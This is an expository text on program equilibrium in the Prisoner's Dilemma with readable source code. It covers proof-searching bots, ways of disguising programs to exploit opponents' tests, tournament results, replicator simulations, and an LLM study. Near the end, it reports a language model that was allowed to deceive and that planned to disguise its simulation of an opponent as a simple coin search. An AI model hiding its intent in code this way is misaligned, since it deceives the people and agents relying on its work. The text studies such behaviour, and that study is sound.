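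PrudentBot's author could add a comment to the copy of DefectBot that PrudentBot uses. GuardedBot would cooperate with the altered copy and fail the probe, and PrudentBot would earn 3. LenientBot would defect against the altered copy and pass, and both programs would earn 2. This corrects both mistakes until somebody writes a GuardedBot that ignores comments. PrudentBot's author could then disguise DefectBot more thoroughly, for example by adding an instruction to cooperate that never runs. By Rice's theorem, no opponent can recognise every program that always defects, so a disguise always exists. But the players submit their programs without knowing what the other has prepared for, and a more elaborate disguise makes the proofs longer.

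Barasz and colleagues mention a more demanding test among their open problems, in which a program cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and is unexploitable. GuardedBot would fail this test, because a DefectBot with a comment exploits it. LenientBot would also fail, because DefectBot exploits it, so the test corrects only the less harmful of the two mistakes. A program that uses this test is not a modal agent, because the test refers to all possible opponents. Barasz and colleagues ask whether there is a tractable way to study such programs.

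### Programs that test on a stand-in for themselves

PrudentBot combines its probe with a proof about the real match. Some programs consider only how the opponent treats another program, and opponents can exploit them. One is the sample entry in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, the announcement of a contest held in 2013. The entry runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with that program. The announcement then corrects this description, saying that the entry actually tests how the opponent treats "one particular program that always cooperates".

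A program that cooperates with that one text and defects against everything else therefore earns 3 against the sample entry, which earns −1. A program can also exploit the sample entry without matching texts. The sample entry follows the same rule as level 1 of the PsTitTatBot series, and Duclaux and colleagues find that OBot exploits this rule. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the sample entry cooperates with OBot. But the sample entry defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against the sample entry.

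OBot can do this because the sample entry and CooperateBot behave differently. A program that tests its opponent on a stand-in would be safer if the stand-in behaved exactly as the program itself does. Barasz and colleagues describe such a program, JustBot, which uses FairBot:

```
JustBot(X):
    search for a proof in PA that X(FairBot) = C
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

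JustBot and FairBot both search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so they make the same move against every opponent. FairBot obtains its own text by the technique that lets CliqueBot recognise itself, while JustBot contains a stored copy of FairBot's text. The proof therefore describes FairBot's own match, but it doesn't establish how the opponent treats JustBot.

The opponent that exploited TrustingBot also exploits JustBot. It cooperates with the exact text of FairBot and defects against everything else. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates, but the opponent defects because JustBot's text differs from FairBot's. JustBot earns −1 and the opponent earns 3, whereas FairBot would have earned 2 against the same opponent.

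No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way. A modal agent's move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's moves, and PA proves that JustBot and FairBot always make the same move. Every modal agent therefore makes the same move against both. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, PA has proved that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so the agent cooperates with JustBot too.

The choice of stand-in matters. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* assumed that JustBot tested its opponents on CooperateBot. A program that did this would have been a proof-searching version of the tournament's sample entry, and OBot would have exploited it.

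Barasz and colleagues do not expect a JustBot to arise naturally, but a programmer could produce one by accident. Suppose someone stores FairBot's text inside FairBot by hand, then edits the program and forgets to update the stored text. The edited program will check whether its opponents cooperate with an earlier version of itself.

### Changes that the other player cannot see

The opponent that exploits JustBot changes what it does in the real match without changing anything that JustBot checks. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem about their games of partial transparency, where each program receives only a probability distribution over possible opponents. This distribution is the program's belief, and it depends on which program the other player actually submitted.

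A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with another that makes any move the player wants. More exactly, for every program that the player might submit, every belief that the program might receive, and each of the two moves, there has to be a replacement that satisfies two conditions:

- The other player's program receives the same belief about the replacement as about the original.
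- The replacement makes the chosen move when it receives the given belief.

**Theorem.** If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

"Pure" means that no player chooses at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so program games of this kind have no equilibrium in which anyone cooperates. The proof for this game is short:

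1. Suppose that two programs form an equilibrium and that player 1's program cooperates.
2. Player 1 has a replacement that gives player 2's program the same belief and defects.
3. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it makes the same move as before.
4. Player 1 now earns one unit more, so the original programs were not in equilibrium. Player 1's program must therefore defect, and by the same argument so must player 2's.
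5. Two DefectBots remain an equilibrium whatever the programs learn about each other, since DefectBot ignores what it learns.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if at least one player has undetectable deviations, both players defect in every pure equilibrium. Steps 1 to 4 show that the player with undetectable deviations defects. The other player would then earn −1 by cooperating, but can always get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too.

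A player can have undetectable deviations only if every group of programs that look the same to the other player contains at least one that cooperates on a given belief and one that defects on it. Each group therefore needs at least two programs, so a player with eight programs can have undetectable deviations only if they produce at most four different beliefs. If the other player's program reads the full code, no deviation is undetectable, because any change to the code is visible.

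Duclaux and colleagues point out that the theorem limits what tests can achieve. If a player learns only how the other's program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, the other player can change the program's behaviour on every other input. Testing then discourages exploitation only if the program cannot distinguish the real match from a test. GuardedBot and LenientBot distinguish the two by comparing texts.

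The theorem doesn't apply to FairBot and PrudentBot because they read the opponent's code and search for a proof about the real match. If their opponent switches to a program that defects against them, the proof no longer exists, and they defect. But PrudentBot's probe alone tests the opponent on a single input, which an opponent can prepare for.

### How sure to be before defecting

If a program cannot tell what kind of opponent it faces, it has to make the same move against every kind it might be facing. Suppose the opponent is CooperateBot with probability q and otherwise cooperates exactly when the program does, as FairBot would if it could prove the program's move.

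- Cooperating earns 2, whichever opponent it is.
- Defecting earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 otherwise, which is 3q on average.

Defecting is better only if 3q exceeds 2, so the program has to be more than two-thirds sure that its opponent is CooperateBot. If q is 0.6, for example, defecting earns 1.8 on average and cooperating earns 2.

The same calculation works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperating earns R, and defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P on average. Defecting is therefore better if

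q > (R − P) / (T − P).

With the payoffs used here, this is (2 − 0)/(3 − 0), or two-thirds. The payoff for cooperating with a defector does not appear, because neither opponent defects against a program that cooperates.

The threshold is lower when the payoff for exploitation is higher. A writer on the forum LessWrong considered a game with payoffs of 10 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The formula gives a threshold of (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 3/8. In that game, a program should defect if the probability that its opponent is a conditional cooperator is below 5/8, even if it is above 1/2.

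The formula also puts a value on identifying the opponent. A program that always identified it correctly would earn 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against the conditional cooperator, an average of 2 + q:

| Probability of CooperateBot | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | Correct identification earns | Gain from identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
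| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The last column shows how much more the program gains by identifying its opponent correctly than by making the better of the two unconditional moves. The gain is largest at the threshold, where the program has the least basis for choosing between those moves, but it is only two-thirds of a unit. If a test lowers the program's payoff by more than that, the program does better to skip the test and make the move with the higher expected payoff.

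Suppose that the opponent could also be DefectBot, with probability d. It is CooperateBot with probability q, and otherwise a conditional cooperator. Cooperating now earns 2 − 3d on average and defecting still earns 3q, so defecting is better if q + d exceeds two-thirds. With these payoffs, defecting gains one unit against either fixed program, so the choice depends only on the total probability that the opponent is one of them.

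The rule also gives a reason to keep using an imperfect probe. Some of the opponents that pass both of PrudentBot's searches may be GuardedBots and the rest FairBots. PrudentBot cooperates with all of them and earns 2 from each. If it defected instead, the GuardedBots would still cooperate but the FairBots would defect. Cooperating is therefore better unless more than two-thirds of these opponents are GuardedBots.

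PrudentBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. If these opponents are a mix of LenientBots and CooperateBots, defecting is better than cooperating only when less than a third of them are LenientBots.

### UncertainBot and TraitorBot

The LessWrong writer built this calculation into a program called UncertainBot. It receives a probability for each opponent it might face and plays the move with the higher average payoff. If the possible opponents are PrudentBot and CooperateBot, UncertainBot uses the threshold above. If they are PrudentBot and DefectBot, with probabilities p and 1 − p, cooperating earns 2p − (1 − p) and defecting earns 0, so UncertainBot cooperates if p is greater than one third. With the writer's own payoffs, the threshold is two-fifths.

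TraitorBot is designed to exploit UncertainBot by reading its beliefs and predicting whether it will cooperate. If UncertainBot assigns a high enough probability to its opponent being PrudentBot, it cooperates, and TraitorBot defects and earns 3. TraitorBot succeeds because UncertainBot has divided all its probability between PrudentBot and DefectBot, leaving none for a program that exploits its beliefs.

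According to its inventor, TraitorBot cooperates when it cannot get away with defecting, and so never does worse than under mutual cooperation. This is true only when UncertainBot cooperates. If UncertainBot defects because it believes it is probably facing DefectBot, TraitorBot earns −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. UncertainBot's beliefs, and therefore its move, are the same whatever TraitorBot does, so the usual dominance argument for defecting applies. A DefectBot that produced the same beliefs in UncertainBot would earn at least as much as TraitorBot without predicting anything.

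Someone who had submitted PrudentBot could make an undetectable deviation by replacing it with a program that defects but leaves UncertainBot's beliefs unchanged. Predicting UncertainBot's move would be useful only if TraitorBot's code or behaviour could affect those beliefs.

UncertainBot can partly protect itself by including TraitorBot among its possible opponents. A sensible TraitorBot always defects, so UncertainBot should count it as another DefectBot. UncertainBot then cooperates only if PrudentBot's probability is still greater than one third after TraitorBot has been given its share of the probability. But UncertainBot cannot list every program someone might write. Its inventor adds that if the list contains one algorithm under two names with different probabilities, the two entries can get different results.

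### Probabilities and Löb's theorem

The calculation for UncertainBot assumes that PrudentBot cooperates exactly when UncertainBot does. This is not obvious, because PrudentBot must prove both that UncertainBot cooperates with it and that UncertainBot defects against DefectBot.

The second proof is a problem if UncertainBot's beliefs are a fixed part of its code. If those beliefs lead it to cooperate, it cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot. It therefore fails the probe and PrudentBot exploits it, leaving UncertainBot with −1 when it expected to gain from cooperating. FairBot would have cooperated, because it only needs to prove that UncertainBot cooperates with it, and PA can prove this by following the arithmetic.

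If the probe instead made UncertainBot certain that its opponent was DefectBot, UncertainBot would defect and pass. It would still cooperate in the real match, where it would act on its original beliefs. The description of UncertainBot does not specify which beliefs it should have during the probe, although PrudentBot's move depends on them.

Its inventor tried to prove mutual cooperation with an argument in the style of Löb's theorem. It starts from a proof that if UncertainBot defects given its beliefs, then PrudentBot defects too. UncertainBot is then supposed to conclude that it should cooperate, and PrudentBot's cooperation is supposed to become provable. The inventor could not make the argument work and suspected that it requires a theory of uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements.

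Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The theorem does not directly determine what happens between two programs that need only be 90 per cent confident of the other's cooperation. Both might reach that confidence and cooperate, or both might fall short of it and defect.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* avoids the problem by giving each program a string of predictions in place of proofs. Its version of FairBot, ProbabilisticFairBot, has a very simple rule:

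```
ProbabilisticFairBot:
    if the prediction string is empty: return C
    otherwise: return the first move in the string
```

Two copies of ProbabilisticFairBot cooperate with probability 1. Accurate predictions alone would not guarantee this. If each program plays the move it predicts the other will play, a prediction of mutual defection is as self-fulfilling as one of mutual cooperation. The construction selects between these outcomes based on what the programs do when they have no prediction. ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates in that case, so its copies settle on cooperation. This default move plays the same role as FairBot's requirement for a proof of cooperation. A similar construction gives a probabilistic version of PrudentBot.

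Letting programs choose their moves at random also creates a bargaining problem, which Barasz and colleagues list among their open questions. Mutual cooperation is no longer the only outcome that two players might agree on. Suppose that one player always cooperates, while the other cooperates 70 per cent of the time and defects the other 30 per cent. The first earns 1.1 on average and the second 2.3, and both prefer this to mutual defection. A program that could predict its opponent well might insist on the larger share, and the opponent would have to choose between accepting a mildly exploitative offer and getting nothing.

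### TauDupocBot

Duclaux and colleagues combine probabilities with proofs in a different way. Their TauDupocBot does not put probabilities on mathematical statements. It is uncertain only about which program it faces, and uses proofs to find out what each possible opponent would do:

```
TauDupocBot(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program X that has some probability in the belief:
        search for a proof of at most k symbols that X cooperates
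            when X is certain that it faces TauDupocBot
        if there is one: add the probability of X to the total
    if the total is at least α: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how cautious the program is. Suppose its belief gives a probability of 0.5 to a conditional cooperator that provably cooperates, 0.3 to CooperateBot and 0.2 to DefectBot. The first two probabilities add up to 0.8, so TauDupocBot cooperates if α is 0.8 or less. Duclaux and colleagues extend other programs in the same way. Each extended program works out which possible opponents the original would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is high enough. In their simulations, more cautious programs needed more precise information to sustain cooperation.

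If the belief identifies the opponent with certainty, TauDupocBot works like DupocBot, which is unexploitable. With less exact beliefs, it loses this protection because the real opponent may not be one of the programs included in the total. This can happen even though the proofs are valid and every included program does cooperate when it is certain of facing TauDupocBot. If DefectBot produces the belief in the example, TauDupocBot with a caution of 0.8 cooperates and earns −1.

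Raising α to 1 does not always help. TauDupocBot then cooperates only if every program to which its belief assigns nonzero probability is a proven cooperator, but that belief may assign the real opponent zero probability. UncertainBot was vulnerable to TraitorBot for the same reason.

TauDupocBot can even lose to a program that it has correctly identified as a cooperator. Like JustBot, it proves something about a situation that differs from the one it is in. Its proofs concern opponents that are certain whom they face, but in the match the opponent also has only a belief. Suppose two TauDupocBots, with cautions of 0.5 and 0.9, each receive a belief with a total of 0.8. With large enough proof budgets, each can prove that the other would cooperate if it were certain of its opponent. But only the less cautious program cooperates in the match, and it earns −1.

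Caution is also a poor substitute for the payoff calculation, because TauDupocBot adds CooperateBot and conditional cooperators together. The next table gives the results for an α of 0.6, assuming that the conditional cooperator makes the same move as TauDupocBot:

| Belief | Total | TauDupocBot's move | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 CooperateBot, 0.1 conditional cooperator | 1 | C | 2 | 2.7 |
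| 0.5 CooperateBot, 0.5 conditional cooperator | 1 | C | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 conditional cooperator, 0.5 DefectBot | 0.5 | D | 0.5 | 0 |

TauDupocBot makes the better move only in the middle row. Lowering α to one third would correct the bottom row, but no value of α gives the better move in both the top and middle rows, because the total is 1 in both. To tell these two rows apart, the program would have to estimate how much of the total comes from opponents that would cooperate anyway. It could run PrudentBot's probe on each possible opponent, but it would then count GuardedBot as a conditional cooperator and LenientBot as a fixed program.

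## What tournaments and simulations show

Whether exploiting CooperateBot is worthwhile depends on which programs other people submit. The entries in a 2013 LessWrong tournament, the one whose sample entry OBot can exploit, show what some people submitted when they were free to choose.

### The 2013 tournament

Each contestant submitted one function written in Scheme, a programming language. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every entry played one match against every other entry, and the highest total score won half a bitcoin. If a program ran out of time or returned anything other than C or D, it scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected.

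The organiser chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail. A commenter found a small exception. Under these payoffs, a defector that makes another defector run out of time still earns 0, but its opponent earns −1 instead of 0, which helps when only the ranking matters.

Three contestants submitted CooperateBots, and nobody submitted a plain DefectBot. One reader first thought that people who submit CooperateBot can't be trying to win. Another replied that people often don't play to win, and that a contestant should allow for this when predicting the other entries.

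At least one of the three had a strategy. This contestant had read the discussion before the deadline and seen far more interest in enforcing mutual cooperation than in exploiting anyone. The contestant guessed that the other programs would cooperate with CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other, and later admitted that the guess was wrong. Someone else asked whether it had been realistic to expect the designers of exploitative programs to describe them in public.

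With the payoffs used here, a program that exploited all three CooperateBots would score three units more than one that cooperated with them. It would lose two units for each other entry that stopped cooperating with it as a result, so exploitation would raise its total score unless at least two entries did so.

But contestants had no reliable way to count such entries. One contestant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. The program they submitted instead defected only against those programs. It would have defected against any contestant who believed the announcement and cooperated with CooperateBot as a result.

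One entry defected in every match, so it was close to a DefectBot, but some programs cooperated with it. According to a commenter, only one of them would have defected against a plain DefectBot, which means that program failed to recognise this entry as a constant defector.

The tournament is good evidence that people submit CooperateBots and that entrants may mislead each other about how they will treat those bots. It is weak evidence about which program is best, because some entries moved at random and each pair met only once, so luck affected the ranking.

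### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues took some of their programs from this tournament but removed chance from the analysis. They calculated the result of every possible match, and then how a large population of such programs would change over time.

The main library consists of CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that run their opponent against other programs. TitForTatBot copies the move its opponent makes against CooperateBot, and DBot reverses the move its opponent makes against DefectBot. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with either CooperateBot or MirrorBot, an auxiliary program that copies what its opponent does against it.

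The table shows the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column. The last column shows that program's average payoff when all eight programs are equally common.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
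| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1† | 2 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1† | 2 | 0.88 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3† | 0 | 3† | 2 | 3 | 1.88 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 |

The daggers mark two matches that depend on the open question about proof length. The table assumes that DupocBot cannot fit a proof of its opponent's cooperation within its budget.

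Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which programs meet at random. A program's share of the population, x, changes at a rate equal to x times the difference between the program's average payoff and the population's, so its share grows when it earns more than average. The model includes no mutation, so a program that is absent at the start never appears.

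They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and every one of them ended in full cooperation:

| Programs left at the end | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

CooperateBot therefore survived in 962 of the 1,000 populations, although DefectBot, DBot and EBot all earn 3 against it.

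### Why CooperateBot survives

The three surviving programs all cooperate with each other, so each earns 2 whatever their shares are. An exploiter can spread among them only if it earns more than 2 on average. Let c be the share of CooperateBots, t the share of TitForTatBots and d the share of DupocBots, with c + t + d = 1. The payoff table then shows what a small number of newcomers would earn:

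| Newcomer | Average payoff | Earns more than 2 if |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3c | c is above 2/3 |
| DBot or EBot | 3c − t − d | c is above 3/4 |
| OBot | 2c + 3t | t is above 2d |
| CupodBot | 2c + 2t − d | never, if there are any DupocBots |

DefectBot can spread only when CooperateBots make up more than two-thirds of the population. The same threshold applies to a program that doesn't know whether its opponent is CooperateBot or a conditional cooperator, because DefectBot also makes the same move against both.

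CooperateBot has no defense against exploitation and earns less than average when all eight programs have equal shares of the population, so its share shrinks at first. But its exploiters also do badly. DBot earns −1 against five of the eight programs, and EBot earns −1 against three. Once the exploiters are gone, CooperateBot earns as much as DupocBot, and its share stops shrinking.

The table also shows why DupocBot is present in every final population. CooperateBots can make up at most 2/3 of the population, and TitForTatBots can be at most twice as common as DupocBots, so DupocBots must make up at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues found the same minimum when they listed the equilibria by computer.

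The search found two other kinds of equilibrium. In one, every program defects, and the population is either all DefectBots or a mix of DefectBots and up to one-third OBots. In the other, half the programs are CooperateBots, one-third are OBots and one-sixth are EBots. All three earn 1.5 on average. EBot exploits CooperateBot, but OBot exploits EBot, which keeps EBot from taking over.

None of the simulated populations settled at this mixture. One reason is that DupocBot also earns 1.5 against it, so a few DupocBots can enter without losing anything. DupocBots earn 2 when they meet each other, while the programs in the mixture earn only 5/6 on average against DupocBot, so DupocBot's advantage grows as it becomes more common.

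### A missing exploiter and an unproved assumption

The simulations don't show that exploiting CooperateBot is a mistake. DBot and EBot do badly partly because neither checks whether its opponent will cooperate with it. As a result, both cooperate with programs that defect against them, and DBot even cooperates with DefectBot.

PrudentBot, which does make this check, is not in the library. If PrudentBots with a large enough budget for the probe entered a population of the three survivors, they would earn 3 against CooperateBot, 2 against DupocBot and 0 against TitForTatBot, which would defect because PrudentBots exploit CooperateBot. Their average would be 3c + 2d, where c, d and t are the population shares of CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot. This is above 2 whenever c is greater than 2t.

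This is the condition found earlier for exploiting CooperateBot when protectors are present, and here the protector is TitForTatBot. Without TitForTatBots, PrudentBot can spread no matter how few CooperateBots there are, and the CooperateBots die out.

Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot with equal budgets. If the required proofs don't fit within those budgets, it would earn only 3c on average, no more than DefectBot.

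The assumption about DBot and EBot matters for the same reason. If DupocBot can prove that they will cooperate, it cooperates with them, and they earn 2 against it instead of −1. Both then exploit CooperateBot without losing DupocBot's cooperation. Among the three survivors, they earn 3c − t + 2d, which is above 2 if c is greater than 3t.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis under this assumption and report the same set of fully cooperative equilibria. But mixtures of only CooperateBot and DupocBot cannot be equilibria under this assumption, including the one with two-thirds CooperateBots that they list. DBot would earn 3c + 2d = 2 + c in such a mixture, so it would spread. Such populations need some TitForTatBots to keep DBot and EBot out.

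Under the new assumption, 959 of the 1,000 simulated populations still reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still defecting at the end of the longest runs. DupocBot can spread in such a population, but only very slowly, because it rarely meets another DupocBot.

The choice of library also made some difference. Removing CupodBot left the share of populations that cooperated at 100 per cent. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot lowered it to 97.5 per cent, because DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot. With two more proof-searching programs, CIMCIC and DIMDID, every population cooperated again, and CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot in all of them. These checks support the finding that programs like DupocBot do well, but none of the added programs both exploits CooperateBot and cooperates reliably with other programs.

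### When programs know less about their opponents

Duclaux and colleagues then repeated the simulations under partial transparency. They generated each program's belief about its opponent from a measure of how much two programs differ, so each belief gave the most weight to programs similar to the real opponent.

One measure counts the opponents against which two programs make different moves. DupocBot differs from TitForTatBot against two of the eight programs, and from CooperateBot against five. A program at distance n receives a weight proportional to e^(−n/T), where the "temperature" T controls how vague the belief is. With T at 1, the belief about a real DupocBot gives a probability of about 0.67 to DupocBot, 0.09 to TitForTatBot and less than 0.01 to CooperateBot. The second measure counts the changes needed to turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other.

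To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about the opponent each belief removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits. If H bits remain, the transparency level is 1 − H/3. The level is 0 if the belief reveals nothing about the opponent and 1 if it identifies the opponent.

Each program uses the same kind of threshold rule as TauDupocBot, with α as its caution level. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

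| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, almost all ended in mutual defection. For example, with behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48.

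The exceptions were three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural beliefs. In those ranges, the populations kept cycling among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of matches.

Low transparency favours defection because switching to DefectBot hardly changes what the other program believes, so the deviation is close to undetectable.

The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that DupocBot's unproved searches fail. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still stable at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, it also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, then disappears and returns as transparency increases. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim a single threshold only under their main assumption.

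### Language models that read programs

The programs in these simulations use fixed rules to analyse their opponents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could do this analysis and whether they would use it to exploit opponents.

Their first test used 239 programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players meet for several rounds and can respond to earlier moves. A model read each program's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also ran the test with comments removed and every name in the code replaced by a meaningless one. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

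| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning first | Disguised code, immediate answer | Disguised code, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | – | 84.2 | – |

The last model, o4-mini, needs no special prompt to reason before answering. It had the highest accuracy of the twelve models, 88 per cent when only comments and class names had been removed from the programs. Models were less accurate on the 85 programs that use random numbers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

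The strongest models clearly didn't depend on helpful names, but the test doesn't show that they can recognise CooperateBot. Tit for tat also cooperates in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator, so the correct answer is the same for both programs. The same problem arises with FairBot. A second question, about the program's moves against a constant defector, would have distinguished CooperateBot from tit for tat.

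A classifier that could tell CooperateBots from conditional cooperators with 88 per cent accuracy might still not be accurate enough to rely on. In a one-shot match with the payoffs used here, a program that relied on it would earn an average of 2.88 against CooperateBot and 1.76 against a conditional cooperator that matches its move. If half its opponents were CooperateBots, it would average 2.32, more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. If only a tenth were, it would average 1.87, and always cooperating would be better.

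### Language models that write programs

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each run, two copies of the model wrote new programs ten times, and each pair of programs played ten rounds. Before writing, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The new programs could also read each other's current code.

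The model received one of three instructions. One told it only to maximise its score, and another to do so as cooperatively as possible while defending itself against exploitation. The third allowed it to mislead its opponent, including through the way its code was written.

All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive type did not score much higher than its opponents. These results are weak evidence of how the models would treat CooperateBot, because the cooperative type had instructions to defend itself. The players could also retaliate in later rounds, which is impossible in a one-shot game.

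The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten versions, and less as the runs went on. After the first version, the models mostly adapted by using the previous program and its results to write the next one. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler, and many ended up close to tit for tat.

The clearest attempt to exploit a fixed program came from the other game in the study, the Coin Game. Two players move around a grid and score a point for each coin they take. If a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. In one run, a model with the deceptive instruction noticed that its opponent used a fixed rule to head for coins and did not respond to the model's own decision rule. The model planned to simulate the opponent's next move and disguise the simulation as a simple search for the nearest coin.

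Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present the resulting program as a notable example of strategic reasoning. The model had correctly classified its opponent as predictable, but the published code appears to contain two mistakes. When the program simulates the opponent, it swaps the colours of the coins, so the simulated opponent usually goes for the wrong one. It also counts taking the opponent's coin as a relative gain of two points, when under the rules the gain is three.

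Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores in a replicator model like the one for the eight programs. In the Coin Game, the type that simply maximised its score took over. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting shares. Each type is defined by an instruction given to a model, and the programs written under one instruction vary, so the result doesn't identify a particular program that would be stable if everyone used it.

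In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring identical code as CliqueBot does. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

The instructions for this experiment suggested rough ways to judge an opponent, such as counting how often cooperating and defecting appear in its code, or assuming that a very short program is simple and perhaps cooperating with it. Neither would be reliable in a one-shot game. FairBot's code includes both moves, while CooperateBot and DefectBot are equally short, and defecting is better against both.
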